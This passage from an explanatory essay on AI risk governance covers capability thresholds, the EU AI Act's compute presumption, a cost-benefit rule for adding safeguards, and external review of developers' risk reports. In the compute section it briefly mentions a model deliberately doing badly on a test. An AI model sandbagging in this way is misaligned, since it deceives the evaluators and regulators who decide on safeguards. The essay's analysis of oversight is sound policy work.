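OpenAI had a similar problem with hacking. Its Preparedness Framework divides dangerous abilities into levels, the highest being Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards at that level even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI assigned Astra that level on 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, and two days later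 began a limited release with restrictions on advanced hacking.

OpenAI therefore acted before it had a definite answer, while Anthropic's survey in February had counted any probability below 50% as a no. The two companies were also trying to measure different things. Testers can watch a model break into a computer, but they can't directly observe how AI changes a year of research, because the same year can't be run both with and without it.

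Developers say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability more often as models come to solve every task on the hardest available test, because such a result shows only that a model's ability is somewhere above that test. Placing the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to build harder tests, since it can avoid the safeguards only by showing that the model is less capable than people fear. If somebody else has to prove the danger, a developer benefits from having poor tests. The drawback of placing the burden on developers is that they may eventually say "cannot rule out" about every new model, and then people couldn't use the phrase to tell which models to worry about most.

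### Computing power as a legal stand-in

Lawmakers can avoid some of these arguments by measuring something simpler than ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test.

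A training-compute threshold can misclassify models in both directions. A developer might use 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold, to train a mediocre model, or half the threshold to train a dangerous one. The EU AI Act allows for both errors. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it using other evidence, including benchmark results and the number of users.

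The Commission can also amend the limit as technology changes, but whether it should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to identify. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If those models need increasing amounts of computing power, the limit should rise to keep separating them from the rest. But if the purpose is to catch models that can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the limit should fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, so it will be far below the limit despite being just as dangerous.

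After training, developers can also increase a model's useful and dangerous abilities by letting it work longer on each problem or giving it better tools. These changes don't affect the number of operations used to train it.

### False alarms and missed dangers

No revision can remove both kinds of error, so someone has to decide which is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and *L* the loss if the model is dangerous and nobody adds them. If the safeguards would prevent that loss, they are worth adding when

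$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If missing a danger would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, acting is justified whenever the probability of danger is above 9%. So a survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50%" can't support a decision to do nothing.

The company making the decision may weigh the two errors differently, because it bears the harm from a false alarm itself, while other people bear most of the harm from a missed danger. If it counts only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger, it will wait until the probability passes 50% before acting. But false alarms do cause harm. *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back a Mythos model from February to June. A series of needless delays could also make people ignore the next warning.

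### Safeguards for revising a test

Outside review is the most obvious protection against a company that corrects only the faults it dislikes. Anthropic now requires one whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model above its research threshold, and the reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. METR nearly meets that standard. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

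Access has limits, however. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. For METR's later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could only redact non-public information, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on one reviewer's judgement.

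The required review covers risk reports but not changes to the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose those changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. An outside reviewer could examine each proposed change before it takes effect and say whether it would alter the verdict on any model the company has already built.

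Such changes are easier to judge later if the developer publishes its reasons. Anthropic keeps a changelog of its policy, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed. Anthropic was less open about the decision of 10 November. Zinner found the decision in the stock market filing, but no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

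A company can also keep running the old test alongside the new one. Anthropic could keep testing whether its models can do an entry-level researcher's job while it measures the pace of progress, and publish both results for several generations of models. If the results differed, readers would know that the new wording mattered and could ask why. Even a saturated test is still useful, because it shows what the old rule would have required.

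Finally, a policy can set a default for periods when no valid test exists. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it wouldn't rely only on subjective judgements about the threshold. The EU's presumption about computing power is also a default, because it applies until the developer successfully challenges it.

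The people bound by a default will rewrite it if it is too burdensome to follow, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next big training run by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The blog objects that nobody outside the company can verify either promise. Amodei also asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. A legal waiting period would also bind competitors, which would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its earlier pledge, and regulators could check the dates.
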